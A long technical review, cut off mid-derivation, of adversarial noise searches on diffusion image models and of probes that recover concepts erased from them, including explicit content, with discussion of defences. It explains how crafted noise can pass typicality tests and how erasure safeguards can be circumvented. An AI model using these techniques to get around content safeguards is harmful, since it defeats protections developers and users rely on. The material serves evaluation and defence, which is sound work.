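The main change is in how the gradient reaches d. Liu and colleagues found that it nearly vanished on its way back through all the denoising steps, so they gave d a shorter route to the image. During the search, the sampler also mixes the perturbation into a much later state:

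z*_t = 0.9 z_t + 0.1 d, at t = 20.

This temporary residual connection lets backpropagation skip the earlier steps. SAGE computes the gradient with respect to the state at t = 20 but uses it to update the starting noise. A change that would damage the image when made at t = 20 might not do so when made to the starting noise. In the earlier Gaussian example it would, because each sampling step rescales a direction without reversing it, and the update uses only the gradient's sign. A trained network can also shift and distort patterns, so the method has to be tested by experiment.

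After the search, the researchers remove the connection and generate the final image from z_T + d in the ordinary way, so the reported failures don't depend on the connection. They also compared 256,000 pairs of images generated with and without it, and the classifier's top label differed in only 0.02% of the pairs.

The exact position of the connection mattered little. Liu and colleagues tried six positions between t = 1 and t = 40, with 100 searches each, and people confirmed failures in 69% to 78% of the searches. At t = 1, where the gradient passes through hardly any of the sampler, the rate was still 71%. A crude gradient seems good enough to find failures of this kind.

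The judge combines several networks. If P_i is the probability that network i assigns to the object, the score is

J = Σ_i (1 − 2P_i),

so each network contributes −1 when it is certain that the object is there and +1 when it is certain that it isn't. The ensemble includes two image classifiers, one of them chosen for its robustness to damaged pictures, and an object detector. These networks still made mistakes when the style of a picture changed drastically, so Liu and colleagues trained another classifier on outlines alone. A cat painted in strange colours keeps its outline. This is the classifier that, as described earlier, more than doubled the share of failures that people confirmed.

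### Results on models from 2021 to 2023

Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. The researchers ran 512 searches per experiment. They called noise atypical if it failed the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of values looks Gaussian, or if its mean or variance was too far from 0 and 1. The last column covers successful searches only.

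| Model | Search | Failures according to the judge | Failures confirmed by people | Atypical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | PGD | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd (2023) | PGD | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd (2023) | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE (2021) | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, only about 3% of the PGD searches produced a confirmed failure from noise that passed the tests, compared with about 70% for SAGE. The 12.7% figure for atypical noise overstates the problem, because the Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level also rejects about 5% of true Gaussian draws.

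However, the PGD baseline may be unfairly weak. To fit it on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, Liu and colleagues ran it in 16-bit precision, which rounds numbers much smaller than 0.0000001 to zero. If the gradient was already tiny, much of it could have been rounded to zero. PGD with checkpointing and full precision would be a better comparison.

SAGE found both distorted pictures and natural-looking ones without the object. When the search also targeted a particular class, classifiers confidently assigned that class to distorted images that people couldn't make sense of. One image was mostly white texture with black spots, a pattern typical of Dalmatians.

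Liu and colleagues claim that the failures occupy regions of the noise space rather than isolated points. Starting from a noise that gave a distorted image, they gradually widened the range allowed for each value until the noise became an outlier or the image was no longer distorted. Every sample from the resulting region gave a similar distorted image, even with other prompts. They conclude that ordinary sampling can reach these regions with meaningful probability.

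A connected region of starting noise can still be almost impossible to hit by ordinary sampling. Even if a region very generously allowed every value to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, one Gaussian value would fall in that range 68% of the time, but all 16,384 values of a latent would do so with a probability of about 10^−2,700. Ordinary sampling can produce such failures often only if there are enormous numbers of these regions. Generating many images from random seeds would show how often the failures occur.

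Liu and colleagues did this for missing objects, with 5,000 images for each of five categories: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. The table repeats their failure rates from earlier alongside the results of the search.

| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing with random noise | 2.7% | 9.2% | 50.5% |
| Search finds a missing object, according to the judge | 32.0% | 41.5% | 96.5% |
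| Relative size of the failing region | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.060 |

The models rank in the same order on all three measures, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the search can measure a model's stability. But the comparison covers only three models, and the categories aren't representative. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ranked them by how quickly the search succeeded, and picked five common objects from the fragile ones. Failure rates for an average object are probably lower.

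### The length of typical noise

The length of an array is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The square of a standard Gaussian value averages 1, so a draw of 16,384 values has a length of about √16,384 = 128. The standard deviation of this length is 0.7, so nearly all draws have lengths between 126 and 130.

Now add 0.1 to some entries and subtract 0.1 from the others, with signs unrelated to the noise. The cross terms cancel on average, and the new length is

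128 × √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 128.6,

which is quite ordinary. With changes of ±0.3 the length becomes about 133.6, eight standard deviations above the average. No one will ever see a random draw that long.

The length of the noise also depends on the signs of the changes. If each change of 0.1 has the same sign as the value it is added to, the length rises to about 138.4, and if every sign is opposite, it falls to about 118.0. Limiting the change to each entry therefore doesn't guarantee typical noise. SAGE's limit of 1 would allow a length of 181 even if the signs were unrelated to the values. The variance test is much stricter, because changes of about ±0.22 with unrelated signs are enough to reach its threshold of 1.05.

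Maximising the probability density of the noise does not keep it typical. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so the density is highest for an array of zeros. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, use this array as an example of noise that has the highest density but practically never occurs. Arrays with a length near 128 have a lower density, but there are vastly more of them than arrays with a length near zero, which outweighs the difference.

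The regulariser in ReNO takes this into account. For noise with d entries, it is

K(z) = (d − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

which is the log-density of the length, up to a constant. The first term grows because longer arrays are more numerous, and the second falls because each has a lower density. The sum is highest at ‖z‖ = √(d − 1), just below 128 for a latent of this size. Near the peak, K drops by roughly the square of the distance from it, or by 0.4 at a length of 128.6 and by 31 at 133.6.

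ReNO multiplies K by 0.01, so the penalty at 133.6 is only about 0.31. For comparison, optimising the noise of SD-Turbo, a one-step model, raised the score from the reward model ImageReward by 0.69 even when Eyring and colleagues left that score out of the objective. With this weight, a search could gain more reward than it loses to the penalty by moving the noise to a length that never occurs in ordinary sampling. An attacker who uses the same regulariser should also check the final length, because the penalty does not limit it.

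### Atypical noise that passes the tests

K and the Gaussian density both depend only on length, so neither can detect a pattern in the noise. If an attacker adds 0.05 to every entry, the length typically rises to about 128.2, well within the normal range, but the average of the entries is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a length of exactly 128, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it would also pass checks on the mean and variance.

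The Shapiro–Wilk test would reject the checkerboard because it contains only two different values, but the test's result doesn't depend on where the values sit in the array. Sorting an ordinary Gaussian draw, with the smallest values in one corner and the largest in the opposite one, gives a smooth ramp that no random seed would ever produce. Its length, mean, variance and Shapiro–Wilk score are unchanged, so it would pass every typicality test that Liu and colleagues applied. An attacker could even arrange the values to form a rough picture.

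Such patterns affect the generated image. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) gave the one-step version of Flux the prompt "A car" and starting noise whose values had the right distribution but the wrong arrangement. The image was visibly worse than one generated from ordinary noise.

Optimisation may well create such patterns. Eyring and colleagues noticed that ReNO made the images from different seeds more varied, and suggest that it does so by adding structure to the noise. The noise found by SAGE could have added structure too. The 12.7% in the table is the share that failed tests of length and values, and the share with an unusual arrangement could be much higher.

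### Stronger constraints

Tang and colleagues show that an unconstrained search can go badly wrong. They optimised both the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the noise added during sampling to make the image brighter, with the prompt "black duck". After 50 updates the duck was white. The researchers trace this to noise that ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce, though an attacker could report it as a failure to follow the prompt.

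Their test cuts the noise into short pieces z_1, …, z_m, by default m = 8,192 pairs for a latent of 16,384 numbers, and computes

M_1 = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i‖ and M_2 = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i z_iᵀ − I‖.

M_1 is large if the values share an offset. M_2 is large if the variance is wrong or if the two numbers in a pair tend to rise and fall together. Known inequalities limit how often Gaussian noise would give such large values. For the offset of 0.05, M_1 is about 0.07, which Gaussian noise would reach less than 1 time in 10,000. In the sorted array, the numbers in each pair are nearly equal, so M_2 is close to 1, which is practically impossible for random noise.

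Tang and colleagues apply the test to 100 random shufflings of the noise and take the lowest probability. Shuffled Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, as they reason, but shuffling also destroys any pattern in the array. Once shuffled, a sorted draw is indistinguishable from an unsorted one, so the check needs to include the original order too. The version they use as a regulariser has the same gap because it averages over random shufflings.

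In tests that paired prompts for black animals with a reward for brightness, and prompts for white animals with a reward for darkness, the regulariser still kept the images much closer to the prompt, though it slowed the search slightly. Many failures found without this constraint would therefore probably disappear if the attacker had to use more typical noise.

Hwang and colleagues look for patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits an array into waves of different frequencies. Gaussian noise has about the same strength at every frequency on average, while a regular pattern is strong at only a few. Their penalty pushes the average magnitude in each group of 16 frequencies towards 0.875, close to the value expected for Gaussian noise. Further terms control the mean and variance.

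Hwang and colleagues tested their new penalty by starting from a checkerboard and reducing the penalty alone. After 10,000 updates, regularisers based on length or on the distribution of values still left a clear checkerboard. The new penalty produced an array that looked like noise, and Flux turned it into a clean picture of a guitar. This is surprising because the method also shuffles the entries before the transform, which should hide the checkerboard. It may work because each new shuffle pushes the entries in a different direction and gradually randomises them. Hwang and colleagues warn that a low penalty doesn't prove that the noise is Gaussian, so the method is better for keeping a search close to Gaussian noise than for certifying its result.

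*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the original order. It divides the frequencies into blocks of 16 and requires the squared magnitudes in each block to add up to exactly 16. An array that alternates between +1 and −1 would have 8,192 in one block and zero in the others. The method replaces each gradient with the closest array that meets these requirements, so every update resembles noise. On one-step Flux, it reached a similar predicted beauty score in 30% of the time the 2025 penalty needed, and scores that the search didn't use stayed high.

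However, the requirement applies to the updates, not to the noise they change. Adding one noise-like array to another can still make the result too long, as the changes of ±0.3 did, so an attacker who uses this method still has to test the final noise.

Length is easier to control. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, write the noise as a length ρ times a direction u and update the two separately. A white-box attacker could do something similar by removing the part of the gradient g that points along u,

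g⊥ = g − (g · u) u,

and then turning u towards g⊥ while keeping ρ fixed. Chang and Ye instead let the length vary a little and pull it back towards its usual range. They designed the method for judges that provide no gradient, where the search has to estimate a direction from a few random trials. Most of such an estimate is random error, which lengthens the noise at every step. In their example, the length drifted out of range and the image collapsed. Controlling the length prevents this, but turning can still lead from an ordinary draw to a checkerboard, so it needs to go together with a test for patterns.

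A sensible check on a finished attack would compare the noise with a thousand ordinary draws on length, distribution of values, correlations between neighbours and the strength of each frequency band, with all values kept in their original order. At least one test should be one that the search didn't optimise, for the same reason that a second judge should count the failures.

### Newer and one-step models

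One-step models make the search much faster. In a comparison where both methods had the same goal, Eyring and colleagues needed 10 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory per image for ReNO on SD-Turbo, while DOODL, the method of Wallace and colleagues, needed 20 minutes and 40 gigabytes on a 50-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Noise found for the one-step version of Flux also worked very well when the model took four steps, so an attacker could search with one step and test the result with more.

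Work on the starting noise of recent few-step models mostly aims at better images. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains a network to correct the noise of SDXL-Turbo and the newer SANA-Sprint, which replaces a separate search for each image. If someone trained such a network with a reward for failures, it could supply bad noise for any number of images with little further computation.

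*It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimises the starting noise for the same two models and PixArt-α to make a set of images more varied. In some cases the optimisation only blurred one image, which increased its measured distance from the others. An attack that maximises distance from a reference image could likewise succeed just by blurring its output.

Adversarial tests on few-step models are rarer. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) runs the ReNO loop on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, but uses it to bring back concepts that the models should have forgotten. SAGE's rates for simple prompts come from models that are now three to five years old, so they aren't reliable estimates for current ones.

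The benchmark results for ReNO give a rough idea of how much an attack on the starting noise could increase the failure rate. On GenEval, which checks images with an object detector, the one-step version of Flux from 2024 drew a single requested object correctly 98% of the time with random noise. It placed two objects in the right positions only 18% of the time, so an attack is hardly necessary for position prompts. For single objects, a 2% failure rate means that 20 random seeds would include at least one failure about a third of the time if all prompts were equally difficult.

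### Comparison with random search

The published figures don't show whether SAGE's gradient search finds failures more often than random sampling would. Its success rate was 80.7%, with up to 500 images generated per search, but there was no control using random noise for the same 20 objects. If one ordinary image in 300 were a failure, 500 random seeds would include at least one failure about 81% of the time.

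The control for the five fragile categories favours random search. The search for missing objects succeeded in 32.0% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, while by the earlier calculation 20 random seeds would find a missing object 42% of the time. The comparison assumes that the categories are equally fragile and that both figures refer to the same categories. If nearly all the failures came from one category, random search would do well there and badly on the rest.

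Random search is also a strong competitor when the goal is to improve images. Eyring and colleagues compared ReNO with ImageSelect, which generates several images from random noise and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. On a test of whether objects have the right colour, SD-Turbo scored 0.55 on its own, 0.72 with ImageSelect and 0.78 with ReNO. Across colour, shape and texture, ImageSelect achieved 61% to 74% of ReNO's improvement. To match the computing time of ReNO's 50 updates, ImageSelect should get roughly 150 random images, again counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

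Random search works well when suitable noise is common, and studies of seeds suggest that it often is. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes findings that some starting noises produce images that match the prompt even with weak guidance, while others lead to images that drift away from it despite strong guidance. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) uses such differences to choose a good seed instead of optimising the noise.

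The gradient has a clearer advantage when failures are rare. If one image in 100,000 fails, 150 random seeds would find a failure only about 0.15% of the time, so even a modest success rate for the attack would be informative. Random sampling and gradient search also work well together. Chang and Ye occasionally try fresh random noise during their search, mainly to escape bad starting points early on, and then refine the best noise with small steps. An attacker could similarly generate a few dozen ordinary images and start the gradient search from the noise that produced the one closest to failing.

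## Searching the noise of models trained to forget a concept

Developers who want a model to stop drawing something, such as a living artist's style, can edit its weights instead of training a new model. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that random seeds sometimes bring the erased content back. An evaluator can also search for starting noise that brings it back, keeping the prompt and weights fixed. If a model edited to stop drawing churches then draws one, it may have kept the ability. But the search may also have put the church into the noise, in which case the picture is weak evidence that the model can still draw churches.

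### What concept erasure changes

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods into fine-tuning, direct calculation of new weights, and intervention during sampling. Fine-tuning methods typically minimise something like

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_erase) − ε_0(z_t, t, c_target)‖²,

where ε_0 is the original network, c_erase is the prompt to be erased and c_target is a replacement. The edited network learns to treat "a church" as if the prompt had asked for something else.

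The method ESD gets its target by turning guidance around. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write this target as

ε* = ε_0(c) − η [ε_0(c) − ε_0(∅)].

At η = 1 the edited model should respond to the prompt as it would to a blank one, and larger values push it further from the concept. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, which takes a second or two. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged.

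All these methods change how a model responds to certain words. Their objectives don't cover other inputs, such as the starting noise, so those inputs can probably still make the model generate churches.

### Recovering the noise behind a photograph

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, looked for this route by starting from real pictures. They encoded a photograph of a church as a clean latent and ran the sampler backwards from it to the starting noise, which is called inversion. They then ran the erased model forwards from that noise, with the photograph's caption as the prompt, and compared the result with the original.

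Since DDIM can't be reversed exactly, the researchers used a method called Renoise, which refines its guess several times at each step.

They tested nine methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The six concepts included churches, parachutes, the tench (a fish) and Van Gogh's style, although not every method was tested on every concept. They reasoned that if a model has forgotten churches, no starting noise should be both likely and able to produce a good picture of one.

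To measure how likely the noise was, they computed its negative log-likelihood under a standard Gaussian. They did this for a set E of images showing the erased concept and a reference set R of everyday photographs without it. The relative distance is

d(E, R) = EMD(E, 𝒩) / EMD(R, 𝒩).

EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the values in one distribution must move to match another, and 𝒩 stands for the values that ordinary Gaussian noise would give. A ratio of 1 means images of the erased concept are as close to ordinary noise as the reference photographs are. Rusanovsky and colleagues give an example of successful forgetting with a ratio of about 43.

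The highest ratio they report in this experiment is 2.49, for ESD and parachutes, though their appendix gives 2.43 for the same case. Reconstructions averaged a PSNR of at least 27 for every concept and method, above the 25 they consider high quality. They conclude that the erased information persists and that erasing a concept fully may be intractable.

### Whether a reconstruction shows that a model can draw churches

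A good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that a model still remembers a concept. A network that had forgotten everything and always predicted zero noise would also reconstruct a church perfectly. Each DDIM step would just multiply the state by α_s/α_t, so inversion would shrink the church's latent and sampling would enlarge it back to its original size. The failure would show in the starting noise, which would be abnormally short. With the noise levels of Ho and colleagues, a latent with a length of about 128 would turn into starting noise with a length below 1.

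The argument therefore depends on the likelihood and how it compares with that for the unedited model. The table gives the range across all erasure methods tested on each concept.

| Concept | PSNR, erased models | PSNR, unedited model | Relative distance, erased models | Relative distance, unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.71–28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 32.33–32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
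| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 27.27–27.61 | 27.61 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |

The PSNR hardly changes between models, which suggests that it is limited by the autoencoder, which erasure doesn't change. Some erased models have larger relative distances than the unedited model, and others have smaller ones. The unedited model, which has forgotten nothing, scored 2.17 for parachutes, so most of ESD's score for them comes from the pictures.

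Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1 means a model erased only the words for a concept. But the unedited model also scores well below 1 for tench, so a low ratio can result from the choice of photographs alone.

The reference set controls for whether an edit has made inversion worse in general, and the unedited model controls for how hard these particular pictures are to invert. There is no comparison with a model trained without any churches. Such a model could still have learned walls, windows, towers and sky, and might reconstruct a church from fairly ordinary noise. Without its score, we don't know what ratio to expect for a truly forgotten concept.

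Calling the recovered noise likely is also problematic. The distances in the appendix are too large to be plain differences in log-likelihood, but they are consistent with squared differences. For ESD and parachutes, the square roots are about 621 for the erased set and 399 for the reference set, and the difference, 222, matches the square root of the distance between the two sets. If this reading is right, the ratio of 2.43 is only about 1.6 before squaring.

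The log-likelihood of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 91, so the noise recovered from parachutes would be about seven standard deviations from ordinary noise, and the noise from the reference photographs more than four. Random seeds would almost never produce either. A small ratio can mean that both sets are unlikely, and a likelihood test also misses patterns in the noise.

One of the researchers' checks gives more support to the measure. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result in a model with churches erased. The PSNR was only 15, compared with 26.3 for the intact picture, and the log-likelihoods imply a noise length of about 133 instead of 126. The test therefore reacts to a picture that looks nothing like a photograph, but this doesn't show that it would react to a natural photograph of something the model can't draw.

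Rusanovsky and colleagues also recovered at least ten quite different starting noises for each of a few images. For each noise, they took the latent of an unrelated photograph, adjusted it until the decoder produced the church, and then inverted it. But the variety arises before the diffusion network is involved, because many latents decode to nearly the same picture. The unedited model gave equally varied noise.

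In this second experiment, erasure sometimes increased the relative distance. It rose from 4.89 in the unedited model to 6.57 with ESD for Van Gogh, and from 2.94 to 4.47 for churches. These figures come from only five pictures per concept, but they fit poorly with the claim that erasure leaves the noise space unchanged.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt, but the model could still draw the concept if something else led it there. In removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept by any route.

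To tell these apart, they tried several probes on models that had each been trained to forget one of ten objects or one of three art styles. One probe, textual inversion, uses gradients to find a text vector that makes the edited model generate the erased concept. Another uses no gradients and adds extra random noise after each denoising step. They ran it several times with different amounts of noise and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept.

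The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead shows how often it recognised other concepts that the model should still generate.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised text vector | Added random noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x (cross-attention only) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
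| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look similar with an ordinary prompt, but they differ sharply when attacked with the optimised text vector. The methods that resist it also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept, almost completely keeps the concept from returning, but the classifier recognises only about half of the model's pictures of unrelated concepts. Some of the method's apparent robustness may therefore come from general damage to the model.

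For most methods, optimised text recovers the forgotten concept more often than added noise does, but this is weaker evidence that the model kept the concept. The search fits the text vector to the concept, so the vector may describe a church using shapes the model was meant to keep. Added noise contains no information about churches. Only the prompt and the final choice of image supply any, so a church that appears this way must come mostly from the weights.

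Selecting the best image from several attempts still needs a control. If Lu and colleagues tried each of their seven noise strengths once, the fair comparison is with seven ordinary seeds. At 4.4% per seed, UCE would fail on at least one of seven seeds about 27% of the time, which is more than the 21.9% the probe achieved. For ESD-u, seven seeds at 1.0% each would give only about 7%, far below the probe's 27.7%, so the extra noise probably does reveal something in that model.

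Part of this effect may come from the sampler. With the standard random sampler and no extra noise, the concept appeared in 13.0% of images for ESD-u and 20.4% for ESD-x. An erasure method tested only with deterministic DDIM may therefore look safer than it is under another common setting.

In another test, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The concept appeared in 42.7% of images for UCE, 36.5% for RECE and 3.2% for STEREO. When the original model ran the first ten steps, the rate for STEREO rose to 21.2%. By that point the partly denoised image contains the outline of the object, so the edited model only has to add the details.

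Lu and colleagues found that ESD and UCE mostly behave as if they avoid the concept, and gradient ascent as if it removes it, though the division isn't clean. Task Vector resisted the optimised text well but still filled in a masked part of *The Starry Night* recognisably, which suggests that a method's resistance to one probe is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

### When the search starts from a picture of the concept

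IVO, a test by Li and colleagues, uses inversion to recover starting noise from reference photographs of the erased concept, then adjusts that noise through a search so that the edited model's noise predictions resemble the original model's. It brought concepts back for 94% of prompts in models edited with ESD, 86% with UCE, and more than half with each of the other six existing methods tested.

These rates count the best of 30 images per prompt, and those images come from only five starting noises, each sampled at six stages of the search. The researchers' figures for ESD with ordinary seeds imply that five random draws would produce at least one image of the concept for about 45% of prompts, if failures were independent. The search reached 60.8% when it started from random noise and 95.4% when it started from reference photographs.

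The photographs made a bigger difference than the search did. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the objective that pulls the edited model towards the original, the success rate was still 90.4%. They checked that the outputs weren't simply copies of the photographs, but the outputs still somewhat resembled them. The starting noise probably already carried part of the parachute. The 60.8% is more informative for an evaluator who wants to know what the weights contain.

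In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) handle the same difficulty better. They find directions in the original model's internal activations that respond to a concept, then add them to the edited model while it generates. As a control, they add random directions built from the same numbers.

After erasure with UCE, the real directions brought back cats in 76% of images, fire hydrants in 92% and bicycles in all of them, while the random directions did so in 0% to 4%. The results for styles were mostly much weaker. Monet's style never came back after any of the six erasure methods, and Van Gogh's came back in at most 15% of images, although Seurat's dotted style returned in most. The published figures use the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene, which slightly inflates the recovery rates.

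The control shows that the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The edited model may still be building a cat from information supplied by the original, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They also found images with cat-like textures and parts but no complete cat. A similar control would help with noise searches. An evaluator could start the same search from photographs of an unrelated object and see how often churches appear.

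### Training on the noise that reveals a concept

Developers can use the results of such a search to improve erasure, whatever it proves about a model's knowledge. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (November 2026), Komaei Koma and colleagues borrow the idea of adversarial training, in which a model learns from the inputs that currently make it fail. They use gradients to search for noise that reveals the erased concept, instead of picking it from random draws as in their earlier remedy.

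The new method alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights θ fixed and searches for noise that makes the current model follow a prompt naming the concept:

z* ≈ argmax_z [R(G_θ(z, p), p) + K(z)].

G_θ is the image generator, p the prompt, R a combination of scores for how well the image fits the prompt and how much people would like it, and K the length penalty from ReNO. The outer step holds z* fixed and updates the weights:

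θ ← θ − η ∇_θ [L_forget(θ; p, z*) + λ L_retain(θ)].

L_forget is the loss that the chosen erasure method already uses, and L_retain protects other concepts. The search then restarts on the updated model, because noise that revealed the concept before the update may no longer do so. The two steps optimise different quantities, so this isn't a true minimax game. A high score for R also doesn't guarantee that the concept is present.

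Komaei Koma and colleagues tested explicit content on the one-step model SD-Turbo with 200 prompts. They generated one image per prompt with a fixed seed and, separately, 20 images per prompt with different seeds. In the table, "selected random noise" is the group's earlier remedy.

| Erasure method | One seed: standard (of 200) | One seed: adversarial | 20 seeds: standard (of 4,000) | 20 seeds: selected random noise | 20 seeds: adversarial |
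|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 13 | 15 | 374 | 671 | 308 |
| EAP | 12 | 14 | 297 | 478 | 168 |
| RECELER | 44 | 7 | 675 | 516 | 65 |
| ESD | 32 | 31 | 800 | 412 | 343 |
| ACE | 27 | 21 | 559 | 628 | 206 |

With ESD, the new training cut failures over 4,000 images from 800 to 343, but the single-seed count fell only from 32 to 31. A test with one seed would have missed almost all of the improvement. With AGE and EAP, the new training would have appeared to make results slightly worse on such a test.

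For ESD, selecting from random candidates already lowers the count to 412, so most of the gain doesn't need a gradient. The remaining difference may not mean much, because results seem to vary a lot between training runs. A simpler selection method gave 581 failures with 4 candidates, 732 with 8 and 833 with 16, although more candidates should help. The gradient search has a much clearer advantage for RECELER, EAP and ACE.

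The counts also fell when people checked 2,000 images per method, from 385 to 195 for ESD, from 362 to 23 for RECELER, and only from 167 to 149 for AGE. On the larger model SDXL-Turbo, the classifier's count for ESD fell from 947 to 568 out of 4,000.

The researchers then repeated the noise search on the finished models. It still raised the classifier's score for explicit content in all five, though by less than in the models with standard erasure. The training makes revealing noise harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

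### Results for styles and objects

A classifier recognised the erased painting style in 87.1% of images from the unedited model. Adversarial training lowered the average recognition rate from 26.1% to 21.4% for ESD, from 31.1% to 20.4% for ACE and from 19.2% to 6.4% for RECELER. EAP's rate hardly changed, from 31.8% to 31.4%.

The averages combine styles that ESD erased completely with others that it hardly changed. After ESD, the classifier no longer recognised Cubism or Pointillism in any image. Its recognition rate fell from 98% to 74% for Impressionism and from 88% to 78% for Monet, but rose from 41% to 53% for Baroque. Both the erasure method and the classifier may have trouble separating these related styles.

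Objects left almost nothing to improve, because standard erasure had already cut average recognition of the erased object from 83.2% to 0.4% or less. With ESD, churches stayed at 2.2% after adversarial training and parachutes at zero. Komaei Koma and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 15% for objects, but for ESD recognition fell only from 0.24% to 0.22%, a difference of probably one image in 5,000. Their headline improvement of 32.66% is the unweighted average of the 15% and the results for explicit content and styles.

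### What the training costs

The search needs gradients and about 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the researchers measured an average time of 0.55 seconds. On SD-Turbo, the adversarial versions needed 62% to 87% fewer weight updates, which the researchers expect to more than offset the computation added by the searches. They tested only fast models. With a 50-step model, each search would have to run the whole sampler many times.

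Other abilities declined somewhat, mostly because of the erasure itself. Before any erasure, the classifier recognised the nine styles that ESD should have kept in 87.1% of images. After erasure, it recognised them in 58.7% with standard training and 64.9% with adversarial training. For RECELER, which gained most in robustness, the figure was 58.6% with standard training and 55.2% with adversarial training. ESD's general image quality also fell slightly, as its Fréchet inception distance rose from 24.8 to 25.6.

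Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use the same two-step design but search for text vectors that reveal the erased concept. Their main finding is that an inner search with too few noise samples misses much of what remains of the concept. For Van Gogh, vectors found with 100 noise samples produced images with a CLIP score of 27.3, compared with 24.8 for vectors found with a single sample. Adding a term that keeps the vector close in meaning to the original prompt raised the single-sample score to 26.7, and their complete method takes about four minutes per concept. A noise search on a one-step generator avoids this problem because its gradient comes from the finished image.

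### Robustness to a different search

Training against one kind of search gives only partial protection against another. AdvUnlearn and STEREO train against adversarial text, and both did well against text attacks in the tests by Li and colleagues. But the search that starts from reference photographs still brought concepts back for 57.5% of prompts with AdvUnlearn and 59.6% with STEREO. The models trained by Komaei Koma and colleagues were tested only against the same search used in their training, so their resistance to noise recovered from photographs is unknown.

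Li and colleagues also propose a defence, CeFlune. It compares the activity of the network's linear layers under a prompt for the concept and under a blank prompt, then retrains only the layers whose activity develops differently under the two. For parachutes, it retrained six layers, which hold about 1% of the model's parameters. The search from reference photographs then succeeded for 43.5% of prompts, compared with about 89% when the researchers retrained six randomly chosen layers instead.

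That is the lowest rate among the nine methods, but it is still high. Erasing parachutes also made the model worse on harmless prompts, lowering the CLIP score from 25.75 to 19.58, by far the largest drop among CeFlune's six concepts on this model.

CeFlune also failed quickly under further training. Li and colleagues trained small added modules on 2,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style, and after 100 updates the style appeared in every test image, compared with 27.5% for AdvUnlearn. Because the training pictures contain the style, the model may have learned it anew rather than recovered it. The same training on a model that had never seen a Van Gogh would show how much was new learning.

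## Adding an adversarial gradient during sampling

An attacker who controls the sampling loop can push the partly denoised image in a harmful direction at each step, without having to change the starting noise. Most published attacks of this kind use the generator to fool a separate image classifier. For example, the attacker asks for a mushroom and steers the sampler towards an image that still shows a mushroom but that the classifier labels as something else. A successful attack is a failure of the classifier, and the generator is only a tool, so the attacker can modify the sampler freely as long as people can still see a mushroom in the image.

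Researchers call such pictures unrestricted adversarial examples because nothing limits how much each pixel can differ from an original image. Many also call them natural, but that is harder to establish.

### From Bayes' rule to a wrong label

Let c be the class that the picture should show and y_a the wrong label that the attacker wants. Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy images of class c that will end up with label y_a:

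p_t(x_t | c, y_a) = p_t(x_t | c) p(y_a | x_t, c) / p(y_a | c).

The denominator doesn't depend on x_t, so it disappears when we take logarithms and differentiate:

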